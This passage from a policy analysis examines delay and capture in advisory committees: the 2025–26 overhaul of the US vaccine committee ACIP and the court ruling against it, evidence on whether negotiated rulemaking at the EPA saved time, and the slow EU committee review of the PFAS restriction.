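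Critics answered the first charge with figures. Genevieve Kanter, who had also studied the FDA's committees, and colleagues reported in 2025 that the share of ACIP members declaring a conflict had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. This undermines the claim that payments explained the committee's recent advice, but it does not rule out a shared professional outlook, which Kennedy's supporters also complain about. *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* (tdefender, 2026) quotes Rick Jaffe, a lawyer for Children's Health Defense, calling ACIP a "captured committee" of scientists who think only of adding vaccines. Children's Health Defense publishes that outlet, campaigns against many vaccine policies, and is trying to join the litigation.

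The charge that the old committee was a rubber stamp got some support from an unexpected source. Demasi reports in *Did the old ACIP make decisions "behind closed doors"* that Jeremy Faust, the editor of the medical news site MedPage Today, described a long private process before the committee's public votes, which were "almost always unanimous". Retsef Levi, one of Kennedy's appointees, said that settling votes in private would have broken the advisory committee law.

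The law has traditionally allowed work groups to meet in private as long as the full committee does its own deliberating. Near-unanimous votes could mean that the full committee did not deliberate for itself, or that people who had spent months on the same evidence agreed about it. Publishing the work groups' minutes, including any dissent, would have helped to settle the question without dismissing anyone.

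The department's point about 2028 is accurate, but it is also an argument against the reset, because terms overlap so that no single government can quickly replace a whole committee. Officials may see that as entrenchment, while their critics see it as independence. Kennedy also removed liaison representatives from the work groups, calling their organisations special interest groups. Some of these organisations do represent doctors who are paid to give vaccines, but the work groups also lost people who had been reviewing the clinical evidence.

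### Changing recommendations with and without the committee

On 27 May 2025, before he dismissed ACIP's members, Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. Nobody consulted the committee. The CDC did so for pregnant women, but for healthy children it only changed the recommendation to shared decision-making.

In June the new committee recommended that manufacturers stop using thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, in flu vaccines. In September it replaced the routine COVID-19 vaccine recommendation with individual decisions. In December it voted 8–3 to leave hepatitis B vaccination, including the dose at birth, to individual decisions when the mother tests negative for the virus. Kirk Milhoan, who chaired the committee, told Demasi that members never knew how a vote would turn out. The split vote is consistent with his account,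 but open disagreement is a poor indicator of whether the members had the expertise to judge the evidence.

The largest change again bypassed the committee. On 5 January 2026 the CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11. President Trump had told the health department to bring the schedule closer to those of other wealthy countries, and O'Neill cited discussions with officials in Japan, Germany and Denmark. Looking abroad was reasonable, since countries differ on vaccines such as the one for hepatitis A. But for each vaccine, an ACIP review would have had to consider the burden of the disease in the United States, the cost and the likely uptake.

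### The ruling of March 2026

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy suspended O'Neill's schedule, the appointments of 13 of the 15 members and the votes the new committee had taken. These temporary orders apply while the case continues and are based on what the plaintiffs are likely to prove.

Judge Murphy found that the CDC could not change the schedule without at least considering ACIP's recommendations, because several statutes tie insurance and public programmes to them. He also found that the government had given no reason for abandoning a decades-old practice. The government had argued that courts could not review its choice of vaccine advice, and its lawyer, answering a question from Murphy, said this would include a policy of encouraging people to catch measles.

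Murphy compared each member's record with the expertise listed in ACIP's charter. He found that six members appeared to have no expertise in vaccines and that three more had too little. Levi, a professor of operations management, had published two papers on vaccines, both within months of his appointment. Robert Malone had worked on the technology behind mRNA vaccines, but more than thirty years earlier. Murphy accepted that most members were accomplished in other fields and that better evidence about them might emerge. The government had given him little beyond the summaries on ACIP's website.

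The selection process also counted against Kennedy. Under the committee's own plan for balanced membership, officials advertised widely, collected references and conflict-of-interest forms, and had a steering committee review the candidates. This usually took about two years. Kennedy's department took less than four months, even on a generous estimate, and published no call for nominations. Murphy concluded that officials had paid little, if any, attention to the legal requirement for balanced membership.

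Murphy's order did not restore the 17 dismissed members. He also gave no relief against the May 2025 order on COVID-19 vaccines, because later changes may have overtaken it or it may never have been a final decision that a court could review. The lawsuit has tested the law's requirement for balance, but not its requirement for safeguards against inappropriate influence, which is the rule aimed most directly at capture by an appointing official. Murphy did not decide whether Kennedy had exerted such influence over the committee.

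### The government's appeal

The administration appealed only the suspension of the appointments, leaving in place for now the parts of the order that stopped the CDC from using O'Neill's schedule and the new committee's votes. In May, Murphy refused to pause the rest of the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Refuses to Halt Suit Challenging RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Changes* (2026).

Woodward and Zorn argue that an appointment has no legal effect on anyone. In their view, any harm comes later, if the CDC director adopts a recommendation, so opponents should challenge that decision. They distinguish the case from the EPA's grant-holder bar, a written rule that excluded a class of scientists, because Kennedy made individual appointments over seven months without such a rule. If the appeals court accepts this argument, an official could unbalance a committee one appointment at a time and avoid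 the legal challenge that a written policy would have drawn.

The government's objection to the remedy is stronger. Murphy suspended 13 members although, by his own count, four of them had meaningful experience with vaccines. The government had proposed suspending only as many as necessary to restore the balance. Murphy thought he would then be choosing the committee himself, and that flaws in the process had tainted all 13 appointments. At a hearing on 6 October, the appeals court's chief judge, David Barron, said the order did not explain why blocking the appointees was justified (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The medical groups' lawyer replied that the suspension protected public health.

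Judge Murphy compared the members' careers with criteria that the health department had written, and did not have to judge any vaccine research. The suspended members still say that a judge should not be assessing scientists, and Levi said he did not understand how Murphy thought himself qualified to do so. Malone (2026), in *The Administrative State vs. The People's Mandate*, argues more broadly that the ruling protects an entrenched bureaucracy from a government that voters chose. But voters also choose Congress, which wrote the requirement for balance, gave ACIP its role, and can repeal the requirement if it is a bad one.

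### New rules for the committee

While the case continued, the health department rewrote ACIP's charter. A version published in April broadened the range of members' expertise, adding fields such as toxicology and biostatistics. Jaffe welcomed this, saying it greatly widened the pool of qualified candidates. In a statement published by the American College of Physicians (2026), more than 130 medical, nursing and patient groups objected that the new focus and membership could undermine confidence in vaccines. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New ACIP Charter Signals Possible Change in Priorities for Committee* (2026) described the renewal as routine but the new wording as a clue to Kennedy's priorities.

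The charter then lapsed because the CDC missed a new timing requirement for announcing its renewal, and the agency had to re-establish the committee in May, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The notice again states that the health secretary selects the members. It also states that the selection process will include wide outreach and balancing of expertise, the steps that Murphy said Kennedy had skipped.

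The new charter gives officials more control over the agenda. The old one committed ACIP to three public meetings a year. Under the new one, a CDC official consults the chair and then decides when the committee meets, as CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* reports. An official who expected an unwelcome vote could therefore postpone the meeting, and there would be no dismissals to challenge in court.

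The charter also revises the list of liaison organisations, although it still has 33 of them alongside up to 19 voting members, according to Drug Topics (2026). PIDS, the society of specialists in children's infectious diseases, warned in *New ACIP Charter Will Delay Vaccine Access* (2026) that the charter's emphasis on gaps in the data could become a reason to delay or withdraw recommendations. Looking for gaps is a normal part of assessing a vaccine, so the effect will depend largely on whether members also weigh the harm from the disease.

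### A committee that cannot meet

ACIP has not met since December 2025. It lacks the quorum it needs to vote, and the government says it hesitates to appoint new members because a court might block them too. But Murphy had not forbidden new appointments. The department could have started an open search in the spring, but it published its call for nominations only on 30 October, with applications due by 31 December. The delay since March therefore comes partly from the order and partly from the government's response to it. The call does not say whether the department will replace the whole panel (Demasi 2026, *Kennedy moves to rebuild ACIP*).

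The freeze keeps most of the older recommendations in force, which suits the medical groups that sued, but it also blocks changes they might want. In August 2026 the FDA approved Moderna's mFLUSIVA, the first mRNA flu vaccine, for adults aged 50 and over. Without an ACIP recommendation, private insurers do not have to pay for it. International Business Times UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* (2026) describes a 63-year-old with asthma who had to pay $40.

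The gap mostly affects people aged 50 to 64, because Medicare, the public programme for older people, covers flu vaccines under a separate law. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* (2026) adds that in some states pharmacists may give only the vaccines that ACIP recommends. Ordinary flu vaccines are still free for most people, and insurers have promised to keep covering everything on ACIP's existing list until the end of 2027.

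The administration's own plans have stalled as well. In June President Trump ordered the CDC and ACIP to update the childhood schedule, but ACIP had no quorum and could not do so. *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* (Jaxen, 2026), from a newsletter sympathetic to Kennedy's aims, reports that by November officials had missed a deadline for new childhood recommendations. Jaxen also reports that the next meeting is set for 24 to 26 February 2027, after three cancellations.

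Under insurance rules, a short delay in a vaccine recommendation can postpone required coverage by a year. For plans that follow the calendar year, a recommendation made in December 2026 would require coverage from January 2028, while one made in January 2027 might not require it until January 2029. Even if the February meeting goes ahead and ACIP recommends mFLUSIVA, some people may therefore have to pay for it themselves for almost two more years.

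## Negotiated rulemaking: do stakeholder committees save time?

It is hard to tell how long decisions would have taken without the FDA, EPA and vaccine committees. Negotiated rulemaking allows a better comparison because US agencies have written a few of their rules this way and the rest without it. The agency brings together the people a planned rule would affect and asks them to agree on a draft before it publishes a proposal for public comment.

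Agencies ordinarily publish a proposal, take comments and issue a final rule, and those who dislike the result may sue. In 1982, Philip Harter, an administrative lawyer, argued that direct negotiation could make rules quicker, cheaper and more acceptable. According to *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2024), he had only some rules in mind, "not all or even most". The Federal Aviation Administration began the first formal negotiation in 1983, and Congress endorsed the method in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990.

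### How a negotiation works

*Reg Neg Redux* (Schuck and Kochevar, 2014) describes the steps in the Act. The agency head first considers whether the rule affects a limited number of interests and whether their representatives are likely to agree within a fixed period. The agency then publishes a notice that lists those interests and proposes someone to represent each. Anyone left out has 30 days to apply for a seat. The committee normally has no more than 25 members, including at least one from the agency, and a neutral facilitator can chair it. Consensus means that everyone agrees, unless the members unanimously decide to accept less. The agency generally uses the agreed text as its proposal, but the Act doesn't require this, and the agency must still take public comments.

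In the 1990s, the EPA negotiated a rule on toxic fumes from wood furniture coatings with furniture makers, coating suppliers and environmental groups. The environmental groups worried that manufacturers would switch to other hazardous chemicals that the rule didn't cover, so the committee added a list of chemicals "of potential concern".

Unlike a linking committee, a negotiated rulemaking committee brings risk managers together with stakeholders, and risk assessors only give technical advice. It also disbands once the rule is finished, and it aims for unanimity, whereas the Interface Committee would have recorded disagreements. Even so, researchers can use these committees to test whether giving stakeholders seats causes delay, as many of the European food experts feared, or prevents it.

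### The dispute over duration

An early study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong seemed to show that negotiation saved a lot of time. The 150 more substantial EPA rules they studied took an average of 1,108 days from entry into the agency's internal tracking system to completion. The four negotiated rules from the same period averaged 778 days, about 11 months less. In 1993, Vice President Al Gore's review of government performance relied on this result in urging agencies to negotiate more often.

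Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, looked at all 12 negotiated rules that the EPA had completed by the end of 1996. From the day the EPA announced that it intended to form a committee to the day it published the final rule, they took an average of 1,013 days, only 95 fewer than Kerwin and Furlong's figure for EPA rules in general. The four rules in the earlier study were unusually quick. They averaged 647 days by the same count, while the other eight averaged about 1,197.

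Harter called the comparison "meaningless" and "fundamentally flawed". He objected to the start dates, citing Coast Guard and aviation rules for which the agency had published a proposal before it decided to negotiate. Measuring from the first notice would count time that passed before the negotiation began. Coglianese replied that he measured only from when an agency announced its plan to negotiate, which if anything favoured negotiation, because agencies do a lot of preparation before the announcement. For Kerwin and Furlong's four rules, the average duration was 131 days longer when measured from internal files than from published notices.

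Harter's other objection concerned a rule on equipment leaks at chemical plants. The committee had finished its work by 1990, but Congress then amended the Clean Air Act, and the EPA included the agreement in a much larger rule that it issued in 1994. Coglianese accepted that the new law had caused delay but pointed out that new laws delay ordinary rules too. Subtracting such delays only from the negotiated rules would bias the comparison.

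Coglianese published the dates for every completed rule, so readers can see how much these choices matter. The table compares the average time for the EPA's negotiated rules, calculated in different ways, with the 1,108 days for its rules in general.

| Negotiated rules included | Average days | Difference from 1,108 |
|---|---|---|
| Kerwin and Furlong's four, from internal files | 778 | 330 fewer |
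| All 12, from the published notice | 1,013 | 95 fewer |
| All 12, adding 131 days for preparation | 1,144 | 36 more |
| All 12, stopping the clock for equipment leaks in July 1990 | 898 | 210 fewer |
| All 12, with both adjustments | 1,029 | 79 fewer |
| Ten, leaving out equipment leaks and farmworker protection | 781 | 327 fewer |
| 15, as if three unfinished rules had ended in December 1996 | 1,129 | 21 more |

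The July 1990 date favors Harter's side because it treats the equipment leaks rule as complete when the EPA gave notice of the committee's last open meeting. Leaving out the rule on protecting farmworkers from pesticides is harder to justify. That rule took almost seven years from the EPA's announcement to the final text, and one party walked out of the talks. An agency deciding whether to negotiate can't know in advance which talks will fail, so the average should include the failures, even though a defender of negotiation could say that the farmworker rule was no longer a negotiated rule after the walkout.

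With only 12 negotiated rules, two slow ones can change the answer this much. The 12 took between 290 and 2,528 days, and the standard error of their average is about 180 days, so a difference of 95 days could easily be due to chance. The medians, which a few extreme cases affect less, were 777 days for the 12 negotiated rules and 872 for EPA rules in general. Even in Kerwin and Furlong's own study, the medians were almost the same, at 868 and 872 days. Their comparison group also covered only rules begun in the late 1980s, whereas the EPA started the 12 negotiated ones between 1984 and 1992.

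Harter renewed his criticism in 2000 and added that negotiation had produced demonstrably better rules. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001), Coglianese replied that Harter had disregarded basic standards of empirical research and had no credible evidence of better rules. Coglianese was right that nobody had shown that negotiation saves time, but there are too few figures to rule out a saving or a delay of several months.

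### Lawsuits

Advocates often argued for negotiation by claiming that 80% of EPA rules ended up in court. Coglianese traced this figure to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, who had run the agency, and found no analysis behind it. Court records suggested a rate of 26% for rules issued from 1987 to 1991, and 35% for significant rules under two major environmental laws.

Opponents challenged six of the 12 negotiated rules, a higher rate than 35%. But if each negotiated rule had a 35% chance of being challenged, six or more of the 12 would be challenged about one time in five. The record therefore gives little reason to think that negotiation provokes lawsuits, and even less to think that it prevents them.

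The lawsuits also differed in seriousness, which Harter thought Coglianese had failed to appreciate. The challenge to the equipment leaks rule mostly attacked parts that the committee had never negotiated. A water suppliers' association withdrew its challenge to a rule on drinking water data after several months of talks with the EPA. Judges decided only two of the six cases, but this is normal for the EPA. Judges decided 29% of all the challenges to its rules filed in the federal appeals court in Washington from 1979 to 1990.

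Coglianese argued that negotiation also creates disputes that could not otherwise arise, over who gets a seat, what the agreement means and whether the agency has kept to it. In 1991 oil companies, car makers, environmental groups and others agreed on rules for cleaner petrol, which one report called "nearly litigation-proof". Within ten days of the final rule in 1994, the American Petroleum Institute and Texaco had gone to court over the publication of refiners' data. The Institute later accused the EPA of breaking the agreement by limiting nitrogen oxides more tightly in a second phase. The EPA replied that the agreement didn't cover that phase.

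### Which rules agencies choose to negotiate

Agencies don't choose rules for negotiation at random, so the simple averages can mislead. The Act steers them towards rules with few affected parties and a good chance of agreement. The EPA mostly negotiated what one of its reports called "second-tier" rules, which carry out a programme rather than set one up. It never used the method for its national air quality limits, which affect almost every industry. It rejected or abandoned negotiation for two other rules and wrote them in the ordinary way, and opponents later challenged both in court.

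Coglianese concluded that this selection favours negotiation. If agencies pick the easier rules and still save little time, negotiation itself may be slowing them down. The bias could run the other way if an agency negotiates because a rule is stuck. Such a rule would have been slow under any procedure, so the average would not show any time the talks saved. Schuck and Kochevar think negotiation is most valuable in this situation, when ordinary rulemaking has become rigid.

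To check for bias, Coglianese compared the importance of the rules. A third of the negotiated rules were "major", compared with 29% of the significant rules in Kerwin and Furlong's study. A major rule usually costs the economy more than $100 million a year. This suggests that the two groups were similar in scale, but rules with similar costs can differ in how controversial they are. In a better test, EPA staff would nominate suitable rules and then choose at random which ones to negotiate. No agency had tried this when Coglianese wrote.

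### What participants gained and what it cost them

Kerwin and Laura Langbein interviewed 101 people who had taken part in eight EPA negotiations. Of these, 78% said the benefits had exceeded the costs. EPA officials were the most positive, and environmental groups were significantly less satisfied. The sample leaned towards successful talks. Only six interviewees came from the one negotiation that failed to reach consensus, and the researchers dropped the farmworker case because they had trouble finding its participants.

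They then interviewed about 50 people from six ordinary EPA rulemakings. Of these, 76% said the benefits had at least equalled the costs, compared with 85% for negotiated rules, a difference that was not statistically significant. Apparently most participants find rulemaking worthwhile under either procedure. Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, used this research to argue that the main value of negotiation might be legitimacy rather than speed. Participants can also learn from each other. For example, a furniture maker can tell the EPA which solvents it could switch to, which the agency might otherwise have to guess. Schuck and Kochevar thought that better information and greater satisfaction could justify the cost in some cases.

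The main drawback of negotiation is the working time it takes. In a 1987 assessment, the EPA found that its managers spent far more time on a negotiation than they ordinarily spend on a single rule. Two rules that each take three years may need very different amounts of work, because a rule can sit untouched for months while staff do other things. Even if negotiation doesn't delay the rule in question, it may delay others by keeping staff busy.

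This burden is heavier for small groups. A large trade association can send a lawyer and an engineer to months of meetings, while a small environmental group may have to give up most of its other work to attend. The Act generally requires members to pay their own expenses, although an agency may help those who can't afford to attend if it considers their participation necessary. Kerwin and Langbein interviewed only people who had taken part, so their results can't show how many groups stayed away for lack of money or staff.

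### Who got a seat

Agencies choose the members, and the Act prevents courts from reviewing those choices, so opponents of an unbalanced committee can't challenge its membership in court as the medical groups did in the vaccine case. In Kerwin and Langbein's first round of interviews, 12% of participants said they had needed to press the EPA to let them in, and 35% said at least one affected interest had no representative. The 35% figure could be too low, because participants may not have noticed everyone who was missing.

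Some of the groups left out went to court. Three chemical industry associations that had no seat in the furniture talks sued over the list of chemicals "of potential concern". The furniture makers had little reason to resist the list, since they weren't using those chemicals, but the list could harm the companies that sold them. The EPA's final petrol rule made tanker truck companies liable if the fuel they carried didn't meet the standards, although nobody had represented them in the talks. They sued, and the EPA agreed to revise the rule.

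Adding seats might have prevented both lawsuits, but every new member of a committee that seeks unanimity can block an agreement. An advisory committee like the Interface Committee avoids this problem because it can report a disagreement and let the manager decide. But it would have been less able to settle conflicts, since members who lost the argument would have conceded nothing and could still sue.

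### Later evidence

Stakeholders also have a lot of contact with agencies during ordinary rulemaking. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. According to a summary in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the period before the EPA published its proposal averaged just under four years, with 178 contacts per rule. The whole process for the 12 negotiated rules took less than three years on average, but that period starts at a formal announcement, so the comparison doesn't show that negotiation was faster. Negotiation does replace private contacts with meetings that the public can attend, which is an advantage for anyone worried about capture, whether or not it saves time.

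Later assessments have not settled the dispute. The Congressional Research Service (2006) still noted doubts about whether negotiation sped up rulemaking or reduced lawsuits. Schuck and Kochevar found this criticism true in some cases but not others, and thought negotiation works best when the parties are easy to identify and willing to make concessions. Agencies have rarely used negotiation. From 1983 to 1996, they completed 35 negotiated rules out of about 47,600 final rules.

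Full agreement doesn't guarantee speed either. In its draft report *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2017), ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work, lists the Coast Guard's rule on oil spill plans for ships as reaching full consensus and the EPA's rule on asbestos in schools as reaching only partial consensus. By Coglianese's dates, the Coast Guard took 1,516 days to complete its rule and the EPA took 290.

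## EU chemicals committees and the PFAS restriction: how long two-stage advice takes

EU law sets a time limit for nearly every step in restricting a chemical, which makes delay easier to measure than in American rulemaking. Two committees at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) advise on each proposal. The Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) judges how hazardous the chemical is and how much of it reaches people and the environment. The Committee for Socio-economic Analysis (SEAC) judges the costs and benefits of restricting it. The European Commission then drafts the restriction, and the member states vote on it.

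The largest proposal the committees have handled covers PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), more than 10,000 synthetic chemicals that repel water and grease, withstand heat and break down extremely slowly. Manufacturers use them in rain jackets, frying pans, medical devices and electronics. Studies have linked some of them to cancer and infertility, and The Brussels Times' *EU failing to protect consumers from ‘forever chemicals’* cites estimates that PFAS cost European healthcare €52 billion to €84 billion a year. Companies can go on selling most PFAS until the EU decides, so delay prolongs exposure, as in Huber's account of standard setting.

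### Who advises and who decides

Suppose a chemical plant uses a PFAS seal in a pump. RAC would ask how much PFAS escapes when the seal is made, used and thrown away, and what harm it could do. SEAC would ask whether another material could withstand the same heat and acid, what it would cost, and how long the pump maker would need to switch. SEAC therefore does much of what the SAFE FOODS project proposed for its evaluation stage, but with experts instead of stakeholder representatives.

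National governments choose the candidates for both committees. Under *Article 85 Establishment of the Committees* (2020), ECHA's Management Board appoints one or two members from each country that nominates candidates. Members serve renewable three-year terms. According to a 2023 ECHA board paper, SEAC would have 34 members after a pending appointment, plus four whom the committee had co-opted. No single official can replace a committee chosen this way, whereas the heads of the EPA and the US health department were able to replace theirs.

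Governments can write the proposal, nominate the people who assess it, and vote on the result. The compromise text of a proposed law on ECHA, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would require RAC and SEAC members to be independent and to take no instructions from any government. Member states' representatives endorsed the text in July 2026. Commission staff could attend every meeting as observers, and the committees could invite stakeholders as observers too, but only full members would vote. When members disagreed, the committee would publish the majority and minority positions with the reasons for each.

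Whoever writes the proposal, either a national authority or ECHA itself at the Commission's request, frames the question for both committees. *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), the EU's chemicals law, known as REACH, gives outsiders two formal opportunities to comment. They have six months to respond to the proposal and submit their own economic analyses, and later 60 days to respond to SEAC's draft opinion. If the Commission's draft departs from the committees' advice, it must explain why in detail, much as the EPA administrator must.

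### The PFAS proposal against the legal timetable

Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway registered their intention to propose a PFAS restriction in July 2021, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* (2026). They submitted the proposal on 13 January 2023. ECHA published it on 7 February and opened the consultation on 22 March, according to Mondaq's *PFAS In The EU* (2026). ECHA had received more than 5,600 comments when the consultation closed in September. The five countries used them to revise the proposal, and ECHA published the updated version in August 2025.

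| Step | Time allowed by REACH | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the proposal | 12 months after notifying ECHA | About 18 months, to 13 January 2023 |
| First consultation | 6 months | 22 March to 25 September 2023 |
| RAC's opinion | 9 months, so by December 2023 | 2 March 2026, about 26 months late |
| Consultation on SEAC's draft | 60 days | 26 March to 25 May 2026 |
| SEAC's final opinion | 12 months, so by March 2024 | 19 November 2026, about 32 months late |
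| Commission's draft restriction | 3 months after receiving SEAC's opinion | Still to come |
| Member states' vote | At least 45 days after they receive the draft | Still to come |

The deadlines for the two opinions run from the date of publication, but the table counts from the start of the consultation, which is more generous. ECHA can give SEAC up to 90 extra days if RAC's opinion differs significantly from the proposal, but even with that extension SEAC would have been more than two years late.

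REACH contains a remedy for this kind of delay. If SEAC has not given an opinion by its deadline, ECHA must tell the Commission why, and the Commission is supposed to draft a restriction without the opinion. Read literally, this rule required the Commission to produce a draft in 2024. The Commission waited, understandably, because it would otherwise have had to defend a ban on thousands of chemicals without knowing which uses had substitutes. The remedy works better for a small proposal than for one so large that the committees can't finish on time.

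By early December 2026, ECHA was preparing to send both opinions to the Commission. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reported that legislation was planned for early 2027. If the opinions arrive by the end of December and the Commission takes its full three months, the member states could vote in mid-May at the earliest.

Having two committees caused only a small part of the delay. The committees worked largely in parallel, and SEAC agreed its draft on 10 March 2026, eight days after RAC finished. The second consultation and the final opinion took another eight and a half months, about a fifth of the time since the first consultation opened. SEAC spent nearly six of those months on its final opinion after the comments closed, although REACH requires it to finish "without delay". Merging the committees would therefore save little time unless the EU also shortened or dropped the second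 consultation.

### What the two committees advised

RAC concluded that existing rules do not control the risks and that an EU-wide restriction is the most appropriate response. It estimated that a comprehensive restriction could cut PFAS emissions by about 96% over 30 years, according to Mondaq's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026). It also warned that every exemption would lead to continued emissions. If the EU grants exemptions, RAC wants companies to have a PFAS management plan for each site, label their products and report their emissions to ECHA, according to CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* (2026).

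SEAC agreed that the EU should restrict PFAS as a group, but thought that a full, immediate ban would probably cost society too much because some uses have no substitute yet. Its final opinion supports a ban with exemptions for particular uses and finds the standard 18-month transition period generally appropriate. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026), SEAC considers the exemptions it identified necessary but possibly not sufficient. It could not specify any others because the proposal was so broad and the data had gaps.

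SEAC did not assess eight sectors in detail: printing, sealing, machinery, some medical uses, military uses, explosives, technical textiles, and a mixed group of industrial uses such as solvents. It recommends exempting all uses in these sectors for a limited time, until somebody can judge whether a ban would be proportionate. The pump seal would probably stay on the market, though nobody has shown that it should. The Commission must therefore decide how to treat these sectors without the detailed advice that the two committees exist to provide.

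### Where the time went

The proposal's breadth is the clearest cause of the delay. The committees examined PFAS manufacturing and 14 sectors that use PFAS, from ski wax to semiconductors (Mondaq, *RAC And Draft SEAC Opinions Support REACH PFAS Restriction With Targeted Derogations*, 2026). Each sector needed its own evaluation of emissions, alternatives and costs. The European Court of Auditors attributed the slow progress to the proposal's exceptional scope and complexity (*The EU approach to PFAS (“forever chemicals”)*, 2026). The auditors also found that the EU lacks the information to assess the hazards of most PFAS, even though REACH is supposed to keep chemicals without safety data off the market.

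The comments made the assessment broader. The consultation closed roughly on time, but the five countries then took nearly two years to publish their revised proposal. A presentation by ECHA (2026) confirms that they assessed the eight extra sectors because of the comments. It does not separate the time spent reading comments from the time spent on other revisions, so it does not show how much time a smaller response would have saved.

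The evidence that the committees had too few people is less direct. SEAC's 38 or so members also had other proposals to judge, and on the day they finished their PFAS work they adopted an opinion on chromium compounds, according to TASR's *Európska chemická agentúra podporila obmedzenia večných chemikálií*. The compromise text on ECHA would let the committees add members according to their workload and require the agency to tell governments how much work to expect. EU legislators evidently think capacity is a problem, but they have not estimated how much of the PFAS delay it caused.

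SEAC takes a long time to judge requests for exemptions because it needs evidence about substitutes, and the companies that use PFAS hold much of that evidence. A semiconductor manufacturer's request, for example, might cover dozens of steps in making a chip. SEAC has to decide whether each step has an alternative to PFAS, or recommend an exemption that may be too broad.

Political hesitation was visible well before the committees finished, although it can't explain why they were late. Germany had helped to write the proposal, yet in 2024 its chancellor, Olaf Scholz, told a chemical industry meeting that the government rejected a blanket ban on whole groups of chemicals. In July 2025 the EU's environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, said she saw no reason to ban PFAS that Europe needs, has no alternative to, and can use safely. news.at's *Anhaltende Diskussion um Umgang mit PFAS in der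 EU* reports both statements. After SEAC's final opinion, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission hoped to adopt rules as soon as possible, according to finanzen.at's *EU-Behörde schlägt neue Regeln für Ewigkeitschemikalien vor* (2026).

### How long other restrictions take

The time limits in REACH add up to about two and a half years from the decision to prepare a proposal to the earliest possible vote, but the European Court of Auditors found that restricting a single PFAS takes five years on average. If the member states vote in mid-2027, the group proposal will have taken about six years from July 2021. That is only about a year longer than the average for one PFAS, although the auditors may have counted from a different starting point. Their average also covers only PFAS, and restrictions on other chemicals may take less time.

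Two earlier PFAS restrictions suggest that much of the waiting comes after the committees give their advice. Germany proposed restricting PFHxA, a PFAS linked to stain-resistant textiles and food packaging, in December 2019. The committees finished two years later, and the Commission took another 33 months to adopt the restriction, in September 2024. For PFAS in firefighting foams, the committees finished in June 2023 and the Commission adopted the restriction 28 months later, in October 2025. If the group proposal took as long as PFHxA to go from advice to adoption, the EU would adopt it in about August 2029.

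When the EU restricts one chemical at a time, manufacturers often replace a banned PFAS with a similar one that may be just as harmful, and regulators have to start another slow procedure. The group proposal would prevent this. But according to the auditors, nobody has begun a new procedure to restrict any PFAS at EU level since the five countries submitted it. Meanwhile, some member states have adopted their own stricter rules. The EU might have controlled a few well-studied uses sooner if it had dealt with them separately while the committees worked on the rest.

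### Whether industry used the consultation to gain time

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, accused the chemical industry in November 2026 of stepping up its efforts to weaken the restriction. It warned that large parts of the industry could end up exempt, according to G4Food's *UE nu a reușit să limiteze substanțele chimice toxice „eterne*. Journalists from the Forever Lobbying Project found that lobbyists had falsely claimed that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had classed fluoropolymers as being of low concern. Fluoropolymers are PFAS plastics such as the coating on non-stick pans. The OECD told the journalists that it had never assessed fluoropolymers or set criteria for such a class.

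These findings are stronger evidence that industry sought exemptions than that it sent comments in order to cause delay. But seeking exemptions can also cause delay, and companies have little reason to keep their submissions short, because they keep selling PFAS while officials review them.

Industry's defenders can point out that the comments described real uses the original proposal had not assessed. The five countries, which wanted a near-total ban, thought the eight extra sectors important enough to assess. SEAC, where companies have no vote, also accepted that some applications lack substitutes. A ban written without this information might have removed a medical device that patients need. SEAC kept the standard transition at 18 months even after the second consultation, so it did not give industry everything it might have wanted.

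But a company can show that it uses PFAS without showing that it has no alternative, and SEAC has left this second question for later in the eight sectors. A sector assessed in the original proposal has to justify its exemptions use by use, while one that entered late may receive a temporary exemption for all its uses. In a future case, a company could therefore benefit from withholding information until the committees have no time to examine it. A fixed expiry date would reduce this advantage, particularly if companies had to prove that they still lacked an alternative before getting an extension. In EEB's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026), environmental groups similarly ask for few exemptions, all with strict time limits.

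The industry also objects to restricting PFAS as a group. A trade association quoted in UA.News' *EU auditors criticize slow PFAS regulation* wants to ban only compounds with a proven, uncontrolled risk. This argument is partly persuasive for fluoropolymers, because RAC found limited evidence that they move through the environment, build up in living things or are toxic. But RAC also took into account the other PFAS that escape when fluoropolymers are made and disposed of.

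If regulators applied the association's approach generally, however, most PFAS would stay unrestricted for a very long time. The auditors put the number of PFAS in production and use at more than 1,400. The EU adopted eleven restrictions of all kinds between 2022 and July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU to tighten restrictions on hundreds of hazardous chemicals under updated plan*. At that rate, restricting 1,400 PFAS one by one would take more than 500 years. Regulators could go faster by combining closely related chemicals, but they would then be restricting groups again.

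### Attempts to speed up the procedure

The Commission promised in 2020 to revise REACH, partly to make restrictions quicker. In May 2025 its vice-president Stéphane Séjourné said the revision would mean fewer individual authorisations and more broad restrictions, according to Agence Europe's *Revision of REACH regulation will be guided by "speeding up procedures"* (2025). Authorisation, the other main control in REACH, requires companies to apply for permission to keep using a listed chemical. A Dutch parliamentary report published by Officiële bekendmakingen says the Commission was also considering a shortened procedure for some restrictions. Most parties consulted for that report thought it essential to adapt the procedures and keep to deadlines better.

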